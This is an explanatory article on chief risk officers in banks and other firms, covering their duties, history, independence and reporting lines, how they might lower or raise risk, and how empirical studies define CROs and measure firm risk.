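# Do chief risk officers reduce risk? The empirical evidence, and what it means for AI developers

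## What a chief risk officer does

A chief risk officer (CRO) is the senior executive who oversees risk across a whole firm. In a bank, this includes the risks that borrowers will fail to repay, securities will lose value, depositors will withdraw money faster than the bank can raise it, and the bank's own staff or computers will fail. The CRO usually leads a risk function, meaning the staff, systems and rules that measure and limit these risks. The post began in American finance in the 1990s. Bank supervisors now expect every large bank to have a CRO, and many firms outside finance have one too.

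A bank earns its living by taking risks, so a CRO who drove them to zero would put it out of business. The job is to keep the firm inside a boundary that its board of directors has chosen. Bankers call that boundary the risk appetite. The Basel Committee, in *Corporate governance* (2026), defines it as the total amount and the types of risk that a bank is willing to take on, decided in advance and within what the bank can bear. (The committee brings together bank supervisors from many countries and writes guidelines that national authorities then apply as they see fit.)

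The post is based on enterprise risk management (ERM), which means managing all of a firm's risks together instead of department by department. *The Determinants of Enterprise Risk Management* (Liebenberg and Hoyt, 2003) describes the older arrangement as a set of "silos", in which one unit of a bank dealt with bad loans, another with market prices, and another with cash. Silos waste money because one unit may pay for protection against a loss that a gain elsewhere in the firm would have cancelled. They also hide connections between risks. One division of a bank might lend to property developers while another holds mortgage-backed securities. Both could stay within their own limits, and the bank could still lose heavily on both in the same property slump.

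Someone has to combine the risks that a firm manages in separate silos. Advocates of ERM disagreed early on about whether that should be one person or a committee, and Liebenberg and Hoyt cite a 2002 survey in which firms treated the two as complements. They also report that advocates wanted ERM both to protect firms against losses and to help them choose better investments by showing them their total risk. A firm that chooses its investments this way may not take less risk overall.

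### The work of an ordinary month

Much of a CRO's routine work involves setting and monitoring limits. Suppose a bank's board caps loans on offices and shops at $5 billion. The CRO turns that cap into smaller limits for each lending team. Risk staff then track the total, including loans the bank has promised but not yet paid out, and run stress tests, which estimate how much the bank would lose if, say, rents fell sharply.

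Suppose the total is now $4.8 billion and a developer asks for $400 million. The lending team wants to make the loan, which would take the bank $200 million over its limit. The risk function can tell the team to remove the excess, for instance by selling half the loan to another bank. The bank may instead decide to exceed the limit temporarily. Under the Basel Committee's guidelines, the risk function then reports the exception to the board and checks that the lending stays within its terms.

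The CRO reviews larger decisions before the bank commits to them, including new products, new markets, mergers, outsourcing and unusually big transactions. The risk function considers how the venture might go wrong under several scenarios and checks whether the bank has the people and tools to manage it. If the bank lacks them, the committee advises delaying the venture until it has them. The CRO also helps plan the bank's strategy and capital, and helps design its pay schemes because a bonus for lending volume can cancel much of the effect of risk limits.

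The CRO also reports to the board. Directors need to know how much of each limit the bank has used, which limits it has breached, what managers are doing about the breaches, and the results of the stress tests. *The State of Risk Oversight* (2025), from the American accountants' professional body AICPA and North Carolina State University, covers 273 American organizations, 76 of them in financial services. Nearly half of the financial firms presented between 10 and 19 risks to the board, so a CRO has to leave a lot out. Among financial firms with a risk committee made up of managers, 57% said that it met quarterly and 31% monthly.

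Part of the job is persuading other executives, which no procedure captures. Eric Holmquist, a former CRO of Customers Bank in the United States, told the trade publication Banking Dive that he had built up enough credibility to do this. He could tell fellow executives that a proposal did not fit the bank's strategy or risk appetite and would bring trouble with regulators, and they would come to agree. This is one man's memory of his own influence, so it is weak evidence that the method works. But it does show how a CRO sees the work, which is to raise doubts early so that, if the conversation goes well, nobody has to forbid anything.

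### The three lines, and the CRO's neighbours

Banks commonly divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model, also known as the three lines of defence. The first line is the business units, which take the risks and are accountable for them. The lending team in the example above therefore remains accountable for its loans, however closely the CRO monitors them. The second line, which includes the risk and compliance functions, oversees and challenges the business units. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two.

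Sources disagree about how independent this makes the CRO. The Basel Committee counts risk management among the functions that are independent from management. But the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) says in its text of the model that people in second-line roles help to make management's decisions, and so are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting line. The IIA represents auditors and has an interest in keeping full independence for them, but its description fits the job better. A CRO who proposes the limits and sits in on product decisions can be independent of the lending team, but cannot judge as an outsider whether the limits were sound.

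Internal auditors examine whether controls work, including the CRO's, and report to the board or its audit committee. To stay impartial, they don't design or run what they examine. If the head of audit is also responsible for enterprise risk management, as in some organizations, the Institute of Internal Auditors calls for a qualified outsider to audit that area.

A compliance officer has a narrower job than the CRO, which is to check whether the firm is obeying laws, regulations and its own codes of conduct. A $400 million loan to one developer may be legal but far too large, which is a concern for the CRO, while compliance would deal with a small, safe, profitable account that belongs to a money launderer. The compliance function often reports to the CRO. In AlixPartners' *2026 European Chief Risk Officer Survey* (2026), a consultancy's survey of CROs in finance, 50% oversaw the compliance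 function and 55% the financial crime function, compared with 95% who oversaw operational risk (losses from failed processes, people or systems).

The chief financial officer keeps the accounts and reports the profit. Risk staff rely on those figures, but the Basel Committee says the chief risk officer should not also be the chief financial officer, chief operating officer or chief auditor. It accepts "dual hatting", its term for one person holding two such posts, only where a bank is too small to avoid it.

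The board risk committee handles the same papers as the CRO, but its members are directors with no day-to-day management role. Under the Basel guidelines, most of them are independent of the firm. The committee receives the CRO's reports, oversees the CRO and advises the full board on risk appetite. Many firms have no such committee. Among the boards in the AICPA and NC State survey that had delegated risk oversight, 42% gave it to the audit committee and 33% to a risk committee. In financial services, 19% gave it to the audit committee and 60% to a risk committee.

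### From a business card to a supervisory standard

James Lam is generally thought to be the first chief risk officer (CRO). He took the title in 1993 at GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric. *Organizational responses to risk* (2005), a book chapter on the rise of the CRO, dates the post from his appointment. Lam told Insurance Business that he had joined a unit called GE Capital Markets Services and needed business cards. His boss had not thought of a title and told him to choose one. Companies were getting used to chief information officers, who brought a firm's various technologies together, and Lam proposed the equivalent for risk.

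Lam's job as the first CRO was much wider than the modern one. According to his Stanford Law School biography, he was in charge of business strategy, finance, IT and operations at the unit, as well as risk management and trading oversight. The Basel Committee's current standard would not allow this, because it bars CROs from holding other executive jobs.

Other American financial firms followed in the mid-1990s. The CFO's *Rise of the chief risk officer*, an undated article that seems to come from the early 2000s, reported that 200 companies worldwide had a board-level CRO, some of them outside finance. Lam told Banking Dive that the first CROs dealt with credit, interest rates and market prices, and that CROs took on operational risk after several well-known cases of rogue traders in the mid-1990s.

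Banks and insurers had a particular reason to want a CRO. Liebenberg and Hoyt point out that outsiders find their finances harder to judge than those of other companies, and a CRO gives investors a senior person who can explain the risks. Pressure from regulators also mattered. In a 2002 survey of insurers that Liebenberg and Hoyt cite, more than 70% of Canadian respondents named regulation and governance guidelines as a motive for ERM, compared with fewer than half of the Americans. They also found that most early announcements presented the new CRO as the manager of an ERM programme, while several made after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 stressed accountability and good governance.

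Supervisors became stricter after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The Basel Committee's July 2015 principles called for an independent risk function under a CRO, with the board or its risk committee approving the CRO's appointment or dismissal. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee, summarizes these principles in *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023). US law now requires large banks to have a CRO.

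AICPA reported in 2025 that 45% of the organizations in its survey had a CRO or an equivalent senior risk executive. Among large organizations (revenue above $1 billion) and listed companies, the share was just under two-thirds. AICPA's *Rising Risk Complexity Outpaces Organizations' Strategic Readiness* (September 2026) reported that more organizations were appointing one. These figures depend on what respondents counted as "equivalent". Firms may also have what Liebenberg and Hoyt call a de facto CRO, who does the work under another title.

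### What differs from one CRO to another

The CRO's role can differ considerably between firms, most plainly in rank. Liebenberg and Hoyt described the early CROs as typically board-level appointees, often with advanced degrees, unlike the traditional risk manager. Some CROs today have senior specialists beneath them. Risk.net's *Most banks add ERM heads*, which draws on a 2025 study of 37 institutions, reports that 73% of banks had a separate head of ERM.

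The reporting line, meaning the person or body to whom the CRO answers, varies a great deal, and practice is some way from what supervisors recommend. The Basel Committee wants the CRO to report directly to the board or its risk committee, and to be able to meet them with no executive directors in the room. The answers that AICPA and NC State collected look like this:

| The CRO formally reports to | All organizations | Revenue above $1 billion | Financial services |
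|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive or president | 45% | 45% | 62% |
| Board or a board committee | 23% | 13% | 16% |
| Finance chief | 13% | 21% | 11% |
| General counsel (the head lawyer) | 11% | 17% | 7% |

Most financial firms, the kind the Basel guidelines are written for, have the CRO report to the chief executive. But the table records only the formal reporting line, and a CRO who reports to the chief executive may still meet with the risk committee every month. The groups are also small. If 45% of 273 organizations have a CRO, the first column is based on about 120 answers and the others on fewer.

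Anyone who can dismiss the CRO or cut the CRO's pay can influence what the CRO is willing to say. Lam told Banking Dive that when he chaired the risk committee of E*Trade Bank, he sought a written rule that the chief executive could not hire or fire the CRO, or change the CRO's pay, without the committee's consent. The Basel Committee recommends much the same and adds that a bank should announce a CRO's removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. It also recommends that banks judge risk staff mainly on their own objectives and set their pay independently of the business lines they oversee. A risk officer whose bonus rose with the lending team's profits would have a reason to approve loans without enough scrutiny.

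How much of the firm a CRO can monitor depends on their staff and budget. Risk staff need to understand the products well enough to argue with the people who sell them, so some banks rotate employees between the business lines and the risk function. Rotation can raise the standing of risk work, but it creates a conflict of interest if people oversee activities they used to run.

The last difference is the power to stop a decision. People in the industry once associated the post with a veto, but Holmquist, the former Customers Bank CRO, told Banking Dive that current thinking favours a CRO who leads "by influence, not by authority". The Basel Committee describes a middle course for CROs who sit on a bank's credit committee, the group that approves large loans. Some banks let these CROs block a loan but not approve one, because a CRO who voted for a loan may hesitate to criticize it if it later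 goes bad.

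## How a risk officer could lower or raise a firm's risk

A CRO changes a firm's risk only if someone makes a different decision because the CRO is there, whether the CRO relies on a veto or on persuasion. A lending team may make a smaller loan, or directors may lower a risk limit. But managers may also take on more business because they trust the new controls, which can raise the firm's risk.

### The right amount of risk

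Stulz, in *Risk Management, Governance, Culture, and Risk Taking in Banks*, separates good risks from bad ones. A bad risk loses money on average. His example is a trader who sells what amounts to insurance against a market crash for too low a price. The sales raise the trader's bonus in every year without a crash, and in a crash he would have had no bonus anyway. If he had charged enough, it would have been a good risk. A CRO should help the bank get rid of bad risks when it can do so at a reasonable cost. Whether the bank should take a good risk depends on how much risk it already carries.

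Stulz argues that each bank has a level of risk that is best for its shareholders. A bank that takes too much risk finds it hard to borrow and may lose customers, trading partners and staff, while one that takes too little turns away profitable business. A bank would typically have to give up too many worthwhile projects to earn the top credit rating, AAA. One bank might be worth most with an A rating, a grade at which an average of 0.08% of borrowers defaulted each year from 1981 to 2011. Another bank that relies less on deposits and long-term customers might be worth most at BBB, the next grade down, and would lose a lot of value by being more cautious.

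On this view, a good CRO brings a firm closer to its chosen level of risk, from above or below. Stulz (2014), in *Governance, Risk Management, and Risk-Taking in Banks*, adds that managers left to themselves may take less risk than is good for shareholders, because the managers could lose their jobs if the bank got into trouble. A CRO who corrected this would raise the firm's risk by doing the job well. The natural test is whether the gap between actual and chosen risk narrows after the appointment. But Ellul (2015), in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, points out that outsiders cannot observe the best level of risk for a given bank. Researchers therefore usually measure only whether risk rose or fell.

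The level of risk that suits shareholders may be too high for everyone else. When a large bank fails, it can bring down other banks that lent to it, and its shareholders bear little of that cost. Stulz concludes that better governance can make a bank both more valuable and riskier.

### Blocking or resizing a deal

A CRO can lower risk most directly by having the risk function turn down a deal or cut its size. The business unit then accepts the decision, or brings better deals next time. If this works, deals that need the risk function's approval should go wrong less often than similar deals that don't.

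*Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) tested this on 76,372 mortgage applications to a large European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. The bank paid loan officers according to how much they lent, while risk managers received a fixed salary and took the blame for excessive defaults. Loan officers could approve the safer applications alone, but needed a risk manager's approval if the applicant's credit rating was poor or the loan was large compared with the value of the home.

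In May 2009 the bank extended the approval rule to more applications. Berg compared the change in defaults among loans newly covered by the rule with the change among loans the extension did not affect, and found that the rule cut the odds of default within two years by almost 60%. He also compared applications just on either side of the cut-off, where requiring approval lowered the default rate by about 2.8 percentage points, from 4.36%. Because a bank can always avoid defaults by refusing to lend, Berg also made a rough estimate of how the rejected loans would have performed. They would have defaulted at about four times the rate of the accepted ones and would very likely have lost the bank money.

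The risk managers achieved this while accepting about 80% of the applications they reviewed. In slides for a talk in Chicago, Berg compares them to the devil's advocate, who argues against a candidate for sainthood. The advocate knows no more than anyone else but has different incentives, and his presence is enough to deter weak candidates. If CROs work the same way, counting their vetoes would miss much of their effect.

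Berg's study is strong evidence that a second opinion from someone with different incentives can reduce bad lending, but it is weaker evidence about CROs. The bank had risk managers throughout, and they judged thousands of similar mortgages whose defaults showed up fairly quickly. A CRO reviewing a merger has no such record to learn from.

### When an independent risk manager fails to restrain traders

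*Financial Risk Management*, a 2009 paper by Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, uses a mathematical model to examine when this kind of check breaks down. A trader chooses between a safer and a riskier asset, and a risk manager approves or rejects her choice. The two assets are worth the same on average, but the riskier one gains more if it succeeds and loses more if it fails. The trader gets a bonus if her choice succeeds and pays nothing if it fails, so she tends to prefer the riskier asset.

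Before she chooses, she and the risk manager both see a signal of which asset is likely to succeed. The risk manager then learns how much capital the deal would tie up, and approves it only if his expected reward is greater than that cost. He is therefore more likely to approve an asset that the signal favours. When the signal favours the safer asset, the trader follows it if

*p* × *A*(safer) × *B*(safer) > (1 − *p*) × *A*(riskier) × *B*(riskier)

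where *p* is the chance that the signal is right, *A* is the chance of approval, and *B* is her bonus if the asset succeeds.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the model works. Suppose the signal is right 70% of the time, and the trader's bonus is $300,000 if the safer asset succeeds and $1 million if the riskier one does. An independent risk manager approves the safer asset 70% of the time and the riskier one 30% of the time. The table gives the trader's expected bonus from proposing each asset.

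| Situation | Safer asset | Riskier asset | She picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk manager | $210,000 | $300,000 | Riskier |
| Independent risk manager | $147,000 | $90,000 | Safer |
| As above, but her bonus for the riskier asset doubles | $147,000 | $180,000 | Riskier |
| As above, but the risk manager's reward for the riskier asset doubles instead | $147,000 | $180,000 | Riskier |
| Original rewards, but the signal is right only 60% of the time | $108,000 | $160,000 | Riskier |

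In the third row, the risk manager is as strict as before, but the trader now has so much to gain that she proposes the riskier asset even though he might reject it. Riskier assets have a similar effect because they pay more when they succeed. In the fourth row, the risk manager shares in the gains, so he approves the riskier asset 60% of the time.

Traders can also win over a risk manager, for instance with the prospect of a better-paid job on the trading desk. Landier and colleagues cite Société Générale, the French bank that lost $7.7 billion through a rogue trader in January 2008. The bank's internal inquiry described collusion by an employee in the middle office, which processes and checks trades.

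One remedy in the model is to raise the cost of capital that the risk manager must weigh against a deal when the available information is unfavourable. The risk manager then rejects more of those deals, so the trader has less to gain from proposing them. This works less well if the information is poor or if market prices make risky assets look safe. Some banks did not try this. For example, UBS, a Swiss bank that lost heavily on American mortgages, admitted that it had passed its cheap funding on to its business units without adjusting for how they used it.

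The evidence for the model comes from cases like these, so the model is more useful as a guide to what to measure than as proof of what happened. A researcher would want to know how firms pay traders and risk managers, and how many risk staff later join the desks they monitored.

### Telling the board what business units leave out

Directors rely on others for information about the firm's risks, and business unit managers whose bonuses are at stake have a reason to leave out bad news. A CRO can collect the figures separately and take them to the board, which may respond by lowering a risk limit, raising capital or replacing the executive in charge. The best evidence of this would be board papers showing a warning from the CRO, then a lower limit, then a smaller exposure, but researchers seldom see board papers.

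The CRO may not hear about risks. Stulz warns that employees who see risk managers as "risk police" may keep them out of the conversations in which new risks and faulty models come to light. Directors and executives may also ignore what the CRO tells them. Ellul cites David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the American mortgage company Freddie Mac, who tried to alert senior managers to the dangers of subprime loans but could not restrain them.

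### Finding risks that cross departments

Risk staff add up the positions of the whole firm to find the risks that silos hide. They often use value at risk (VaR), the loss that a firm has a small, stated chance of exceeding over a given period. Stulz imagines a bank with $100 billion of assets and $10 billion of equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The bank has decided to accept a 0.06% chance of failing within a year. If its VaR at that probability is $15 billion, it is taking more risk than it chose, and it should either reduce the risk of its assets or raise more equity.

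Acting on a firm's total risk is harder than calculating it. Ellul notes that if a bank's overall risk appetite stays the same, a higher limit for one unit means a lower limit for another, and managers whose pay depends on their results will resist lower limits. If the CRO succeeds, departments should share fewer large exposures, and their losses should coincide less often. But if the firm finds that its total risk is lower than it had thought, it may take on more, and then its risk will not fall.

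### Posts without influence

Some firms create the post of CRO to satisfy outsiders but give it no power, which is known as symbolic adoption. The CRO writes policies and files reports, and the business units carry on as before. Ellul argues that if risk functions existed only to please regulators, researchers should find no link between their strength and the risks that banks take. But finding no link wouldn't prove that the post is symbolic, because a CRO who lowers some risks and raises others could also leave the total unchanged. Better evidence would be whether the CRO gains staff, attends the meetings where executives choose strategy, and ever gets a proposal changed.

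CROs with the same title can have very different amounts of influence. Mikes, in *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, surveyed and interviewed risk officers at 15 large international banks between June 2006 and June 2007, just before the financial crisis. She found four roles:

- A compliance champion keeps up with regulations and maintains the bank's risk policies. Every modern risk function does some of this.
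- A modelling expert builds advanced models of the whole bank's financial risks, but has less say in strategy.
- A strategic advisor has long experience of what can go wrong, and uses it to challenge the assumptions behind business plans.
- A strategic controller uses models to adjust each business's results for the risk it took, and so influences where the bank puts its capital.

Eight of the 15 CROs were closely involved in strategy, four as advisors and four as controllers. One played a central part in the bank's decision to enter the Chinese market. At most of the other banks, the risk function was busy meeting regulatory deadlines. Compliance work isn't necessarily symbolic, but some of the officers complained that big compliance projects created bureaucracy that got in the way of managing risk. A study that only records whether a bank has a CRO would treat all 15 banks alike.

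Mikes (2011), in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, drew on about a decade of fieldwork and found that risk staff can lose influence by staying independent. She studied two banks in depth, using the pseudonyms Fraser Bank and Goethebank, and did 53 interviews at five others. Fraser Bank's risk staff measured more and more kinds of risk. This approach helped to set risk staff apart as independent experts, but they contributed little to discussions of strategic dangers that nobody could measure. Goethebank's risk staff relied more on judgement and on scenarios of what might go wrong. Risk staff who worked this way seemed to deliberately blur the line between themselves and the business units, because it helped them influence decisions.

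Mikes's fieldwork shows that CROs do different jobs, but not which of those jobs lowers risk. She did not try to link the roles to the banks' results. The crisis was still unfolding when she wrote the earlier paper, and she thought any such link would be a matter of opinion.

### Officers who misjudge the risk

A CRO with real power can still be wrong. Most of the risk models Mikes came across dated from 1998 to 2006, when borrowers rarely defaulted, and few modellers had worked through several long periods of stress. Ellul describes the same problem with mortgage-backed securities, which were too new for anyone to estimate from past data what would happen if house prices fell sharply in many American states at once. If a CRO reports that such assets are safe, executives may buy more of them than they would have otherwise.

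Losses that repeatedly exceeded the risk function's forecasts would be evidence that it underestimates risk. One large loss proves little, because, as Stulz (2022) argues in *Risk Management Failures*, a decision that was reasonable at the time can lose money even if the risk assessment wasn't faulty.

### Expanding because the controls seem good

Better controls can raise a firm's risk by leading it to do more business. Suppose a firm makes 100 deals a year and 2% of them go bad, so it expects two bad deals a year. It appoints a CRO, whose checks cut the rate to 1.5%. Executives trust the new controls and raise the number of deals to 150, so the firm now expects 2.25 bad deals a year. If a bad deal costs as much as before, the firm's expected losses have risen by an eighth, even though each deal is safer. At the 1.5% rate, expected losses are higher than before whenever the firm makes more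 than 133 deals a year.

Shareholders may welcome this. If a bad deal costs $1 million and a good one earns $50,000, expected profit rises from $2.9 million to about $5.1 million. Whether the firm is also closer to failure depends on how much capital it holds and whether its bad deals tend to come in the same year.

Cebenoyan and Strahan, in *Risk Management, Capital Structure and Lending at Banks*, found a similar pattern in banks that managed their credit risk by both buying and selling loans. These banks held less capital than other banks and put a larger share of their assets into risky loans to businesses. The finding is about a technique, not CROs, and banks that already wanted to lend more may have adopted the technique for that reason.

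A firm's risk can also rise without any decision to expand. Other managers may police their own risks less once a risk expert arrives, which researchers call organizational licensing, or the expert may have their own agenda. To detect expansion, a researcher needs to know the number and size of a firm's deals as well as the share that go bad. The researcher also needs a way to tell whether the firm grew because it trusted its controls or because it had become more efficient. In the example above, someone who saw only the fall from 2% to 1.5% would conclude that the CRO had made the firm safer.

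## How studies measure the effect, and why simple comparisons mislead

To test whether CROs make firms safer, researchers have to decide which executives count as CROs and how to measure risk. They have made these choices differently, which explains some of their disagreements. A harder problem, which shared definitions and measures would not solve, is that firms that appoint a CRO already differ from other firms, so a difference in risk between the two groups may have nothing to do with the CRO.

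### Who counts as a chief risk officer

The simplest way to identify a CRO is by job title. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) studied 94 American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) from 2005 to 2015. It counted executives as CROs only if their job title contained the word "risk", which excluded chief credit officers and chief compliance officers. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli) studied 72 large bank holding companies between 1994 and 2009. It also counted chief credit, lending and compliance officers if their job covered the whole company, because at some smaller banks one of them may be in charge of risk.

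The choice of definition greatly affects how many banks count as having a CRO. Under the broader rule, 40% of the banks had one in 1994, 74% in 2000 and all of them by 2008. Balasubramanyan and colleagues, who went by job title, found that four of the 23 banks with at least $50 billion of assets still had no CRO in July 2010. The two samples contain different banks, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues attribute the 100% figure to the broad definition.

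Neither rule suits every bank. The title test counts a "chief credit risk officer" even if the job covers only loans, but misses a chief credit officer who oversees every kind of risk. The broader rule can count a chief lending officer, who runs the lending that a CRO is supposed to check. Once every bank passes the broader rule, researchers also have nothing to compare. Ellul and Yerramilli avoided this problem with their risk management index (RMI), which measures the strength and independence of the risk function. Their banks had a CRO in 81% of the yearly observations, but the CRO was an executive officer in only 40% of them and one of the five best-paid executives in about 20%.

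Some studies use press announcements instead. Pagach and Warr (2008), in *The Characteristics of Firms that Hire Chief Risk Officers*, searched a news database for words such as "named" or "appointed" alongside titles such as "chief risk officer" or "Vice-President - Enterprise Risk Management". Their final sample had 138 appointments at listed companies between 1992 and 2005. If a company had made several announcements, they kept the earliest and assumed that it marked the start of the risk programme. They acknowledge that a firm's first announcement may not be its first appointment. The company may not have announced the first person to hold the post.

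Mistakes about which firms have a CRO, and since when, can make the effect look smaller than it is. Suppose a CRO cuts a firm's volatility by 4 percentage points on average, but a quarter of the announcements in a sample are of replacements for an earlier CRO. Those firms had their reduction years earlier, so the average fall after an announcement is only 3 points. If a quarter of the firms recorded as having no CRO have someone doing the job under another title, the gap between the groups also shrinks from 4 points to 3.

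Poor coding therefore tends to hide a real effect, as long as the mistakes are unrelated to how risky the firms are. But they may be related. If small banks that mostly serve households are more likely to use other titles for the role, identifying CROs by title will put too many of these banks in the group without a CRO, and they may be safer or riskier than big banks for reasons unrelated to having one.

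### Measures based on share prices

Most studies of listed firms measure risk from share prices, which are public and change every trading day. Aggregate risk is the standard deviation of a firm's daily share returns over a year, a return being the percentage gain or loss on the share:

aggregate risk = √[ Σ(*r* − *m*)² / (*n* − 1) ]

Here *r* is the return on each day, *m* is the average daily return, *n* is the number of trading days (about 250), and Σ means the sum over all the days. The median daily volatility in Balasubramanyan and colleagues' sample was 1.7%. Multiplying by the square root of 250, about 15.8, gives an annual volatility of roughly 27%.

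Ellul and Yerramilli use the same name for a measure based on weekly returns. If one day's return doesn't help predict the next, weekly figures will be about 2.2 times as large as daily ones, so readers can't compare the raw numbers across the two studies. Both versions also treat a jump in the share price as being as risky as a fall of the same size.

Tail risk looks only at the falls. It is the average loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year:

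tail risk = −(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₖ) / *k*

where *r*₁ to *r*ₖ are the returns on the worst *k* days. Five per cent of 250 days is 12.5, so a researcher would take the worst 12 or 13. Imagine a bank whose shares lost these percentages on their 12 worst days: 9.0, 7.4, 6.2, 5.5, 4.8, 4.4, 4.0, 3.7, 3.5, 3.2, 3.0 and 2.9. The losses add up to 57.6, and dividing by 12 gives a tail risk of 4.8%. Adding a thirteenth day with a loss of 2.8% would lower it to 4.6%. If the worst day had brought a loss of 21% instead of 9%, tail risk over 12 days would be 5.8%.

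This bank would be fairly typical. Average tail risk was 4.7% in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample and 4.9% in Balasubramanyan and colleagues'.

Ellul and Yerramilli prefer tail risk because they see preventing large losses as the main purpose of a bank's risk function. But the 12 worst days of a calm year may not be very bad. Stulz's trader, who sells insurance against a crash too cheaply, would barely affect his bank's measured tail risk until the crash came.

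Tail risk also overlaps heavily with aggregate risk. If daily returns followed a bell curve centred on zero, tail risk would always be about 2.06 times aggregate risk. Average aggregate risk in Balasubramanyan and colleagues' sample was 2.3%, which would imply a tail risk of 4.7%, very close to the actual average. When a study gets the same result with both measures, the second therefore adds little confirmation.

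An expected default frequency (EDF) is an estimate of the chance that a firm will fail to pay its debts within a given period, usually a year. Balasubramanyan and colleagues took theirs from Moody's, the credit rating company. Models of this type start by working out how far a firm is from default:

distance to default = (value of assets − level at which it defaults) / (value of assets × volatility of assets)

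A bank might have assets worth $100 billion, which typically move by 3% ($3 billion) a year, and it would default if they fell below $94 billion. That $6 billion gap is twice the typical yearly move, so the bank would be two standard deviations from default. The model then converts that distance into a probability of default, using records of how often firms at a similar distance have defaulted. The median bank in Balasubramanyan and colleagues' sample had a 0.41% chance of defaulting within a year.

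An EDF accounts for how much a firm has borrowed, so it is a better guide to failure than volatility alone. But it relies on an asset value estimated from the firm's share price. If investors are too optimistic before a crisis, banks will look further from default than they are.

### Measures based on accounts

Accounting measures don't depend on the mood of investors. Ellul and Yerramilli measure bad loans as

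bad loans = (loans at least 90 days overdue + non-accrual loans) / total assets

A loan is non-accrual when the bank has stopped counting its interest as income because it doubts the borrower will pay. The average was 0.8%.

The ratio of bad loans to assets reacts slowly, since loans that a bank approves today may take years to go bad. Growth can also make the ratio misleadingly low. A bank with $1 billion of bad loans and $100 billion of assets has a ratio of 1%. If it lends another $25 billion, the ratio falls to 0.8%, because none of the new borrowers has had time to miss a payment. A new CRO could raise the ratio by making the bank admit that old loans had gone bad. The ratio also leaves out losses from securities, derivatives and fraud.

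Earnings volatility works for firms that don't lend money. Liebenberg and Hoyt took a firm's earnings before interest and tax over the 12 quarters before the appointment year, and calculated

earnings volatility = standard deviation of quarterly earnings / average quarterly earnings

A firm that earns an average of $100 million a quarter, with a standard deviation of $74 million, scores 0.74, the average for firms that appointed a CRO. The ratio is unreliable when average earnings are close to zero. If the firm averaged $10 million with the same standard deviation, it would score 7.4. Managers can also lower the score by smoothing reported earnings, for instance by choosing when to recognize a loss.

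Pagach and Warr tried to separate unpredictable swings from predictable ones. They predicted each quarter's operating cash flow from the previous quarter's, and used the standard deviation of the prediction errors as the firm's risk score. A firm with steadily growing cash flow would correctly come out as low-risk. But they used only eight quarters per firm, so one unusual quarter could change a firm's score a lot.

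Liebenberg and Hoyt calculated share price volatility from daily prices instead of daily returns, dividing the standard deviation of the price by its average. This formula counts a steady rise in price as volatility. A share that climbed from $50 to $100 in equal daily steps, without a single day of losses, would score 0.19, higher than the average of 0.15 for firms that appointed a CRO.

### Harm to people outside the firm

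All these measures were designed for investors, lenders or the firm itself, and they can miss most of the harm that a firm does to anyone else. Imagine that two banks, each with $10 billion of shareholders' money, both fail. After their assets are sold, one still owes $1 billion and the other $40 billion. Shareholders lose $10 billion in each case, because they can't lose more than their shares are worth, but depositors, lenders or taxpayers lose 40 times as much in the second case. The two banks would also have the same EDF if they were equally likely to default, because an EDF doesn't measure how much damage a default would do.

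Some harm to outsiders does affect a company's share price. A bank that sells customers an unsuitable product may have to pay fines and compensation, and its shares will fall when investors find out. But investors may not find out for years, and they never will if nobody traces the harm back to the bank. Balasubramanyan and colleagues point out that JPMorgan Chase's 2014 annual report listed 13 kinds of risk, including legal, compliance and reputational risk. They chose aggregate risk as their main measure because tail risk probably does not capture them all. However, aggregate risk reflects such dangers only once investors notice them.

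A CRO could therefore steady a firm's share price while doing nothing for the people the firm might hurt. But a CRO who stopped a firm from selling a dangerous but profitable product might prevent a lot of harm without affecting any of these numbers.

### Which firms appoint a CRO

In an early study, Liebenberg and Hoyt examined how firms that appoint CROs differ from those that don't. They found 33 announcements of CRO appointments by American firms between 1997 and 2001 and had enough data to use 26. Fifteen of the firms were in finance, ten in energy, and one was an airline. Liebenberg and Hoyt paired each with a firm in the same narrow industry that had not appointed a CRO and was as close as possible in size.

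Only leverage clearly distinguished the two groups. Liebenberg and Hoyt defined it as long-term debt divided by the sum of long-term debt and the market value of the firm's shares. It averaged 0.38 for firms that appointed a CRO and 0.30 for the others. In their statistical model, leverage had a coefficient of 5.75 (*p* = 0.020), so a firm with leverage 8 percentage points higher than an otherwise similar firm had about 58% higher odds of appointing a CRO. In a sample split evenly between the two groups, that would raise the chance from 50% to about 61%.

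Indebted firms may have more to gain from reassuring lenders. Once a firm has borrowed money, its shareholders may want it to take bigger gambles, since they keep the winnings and lenders bear part of the losses. Lenders expect this and charge more interest. Appointing a CRO may persuade them that the firm won't take those gambles.

The evidence that leverage matters is weak. Liebenberg and Hoyt tested six characteristics, and even if none of them mattered, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one would be significant at the usual 5% level, assuming the tests were independent. The study also doesn't rule out that share price volatility matters. The estimate was positive but far from significant (*p* = 0.213), and with only 52 firms the study could easily have missed a real difference.

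Pagach and Warr compared their 138 appointments with a much larger group of listed firms. They used a hazard model, which estimates each year's chance that a firm without a CRO will appoint one, and so makes use of when firms appointed as well as whether they did. They published the study in *The Journal of Risk and Insurance* in 2011. According to a synopsis of that article by Mattie Merriman, these characteristics made an appointment more likely:

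| Characteristic | Confidence that the link is real |
|---|---|
| More assets | 99% |
| More volatile operating cash flow | 95% |
| More volatile share returns | 95% |
| More shares held by institutions such as pension funds | 95% |
| Chief executive's pay gains more from volatility (separate model) | 90% |

Leverage is missing from the list, although it was among the 2008 draft's findings. The results for banks' capital are also inconsistent. The draft linked appointments to less capital, while Merriman reports a weak link to more capital. The findings on size and volatility look more reliable.

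Share options become more valuable when a share price swings more widely, because their owner profits from a rise and doesn't have to exercise them after a fall. Pagach and Warr therefore expected chief executives with a lot of options to avoid risk management. They found instead that companies with such executives were more likely to appoint a CRO, and suggested that boards do this to restrain them. That explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and their 2008 draft had the necessary pay data for only 77 of the 138 appointments.

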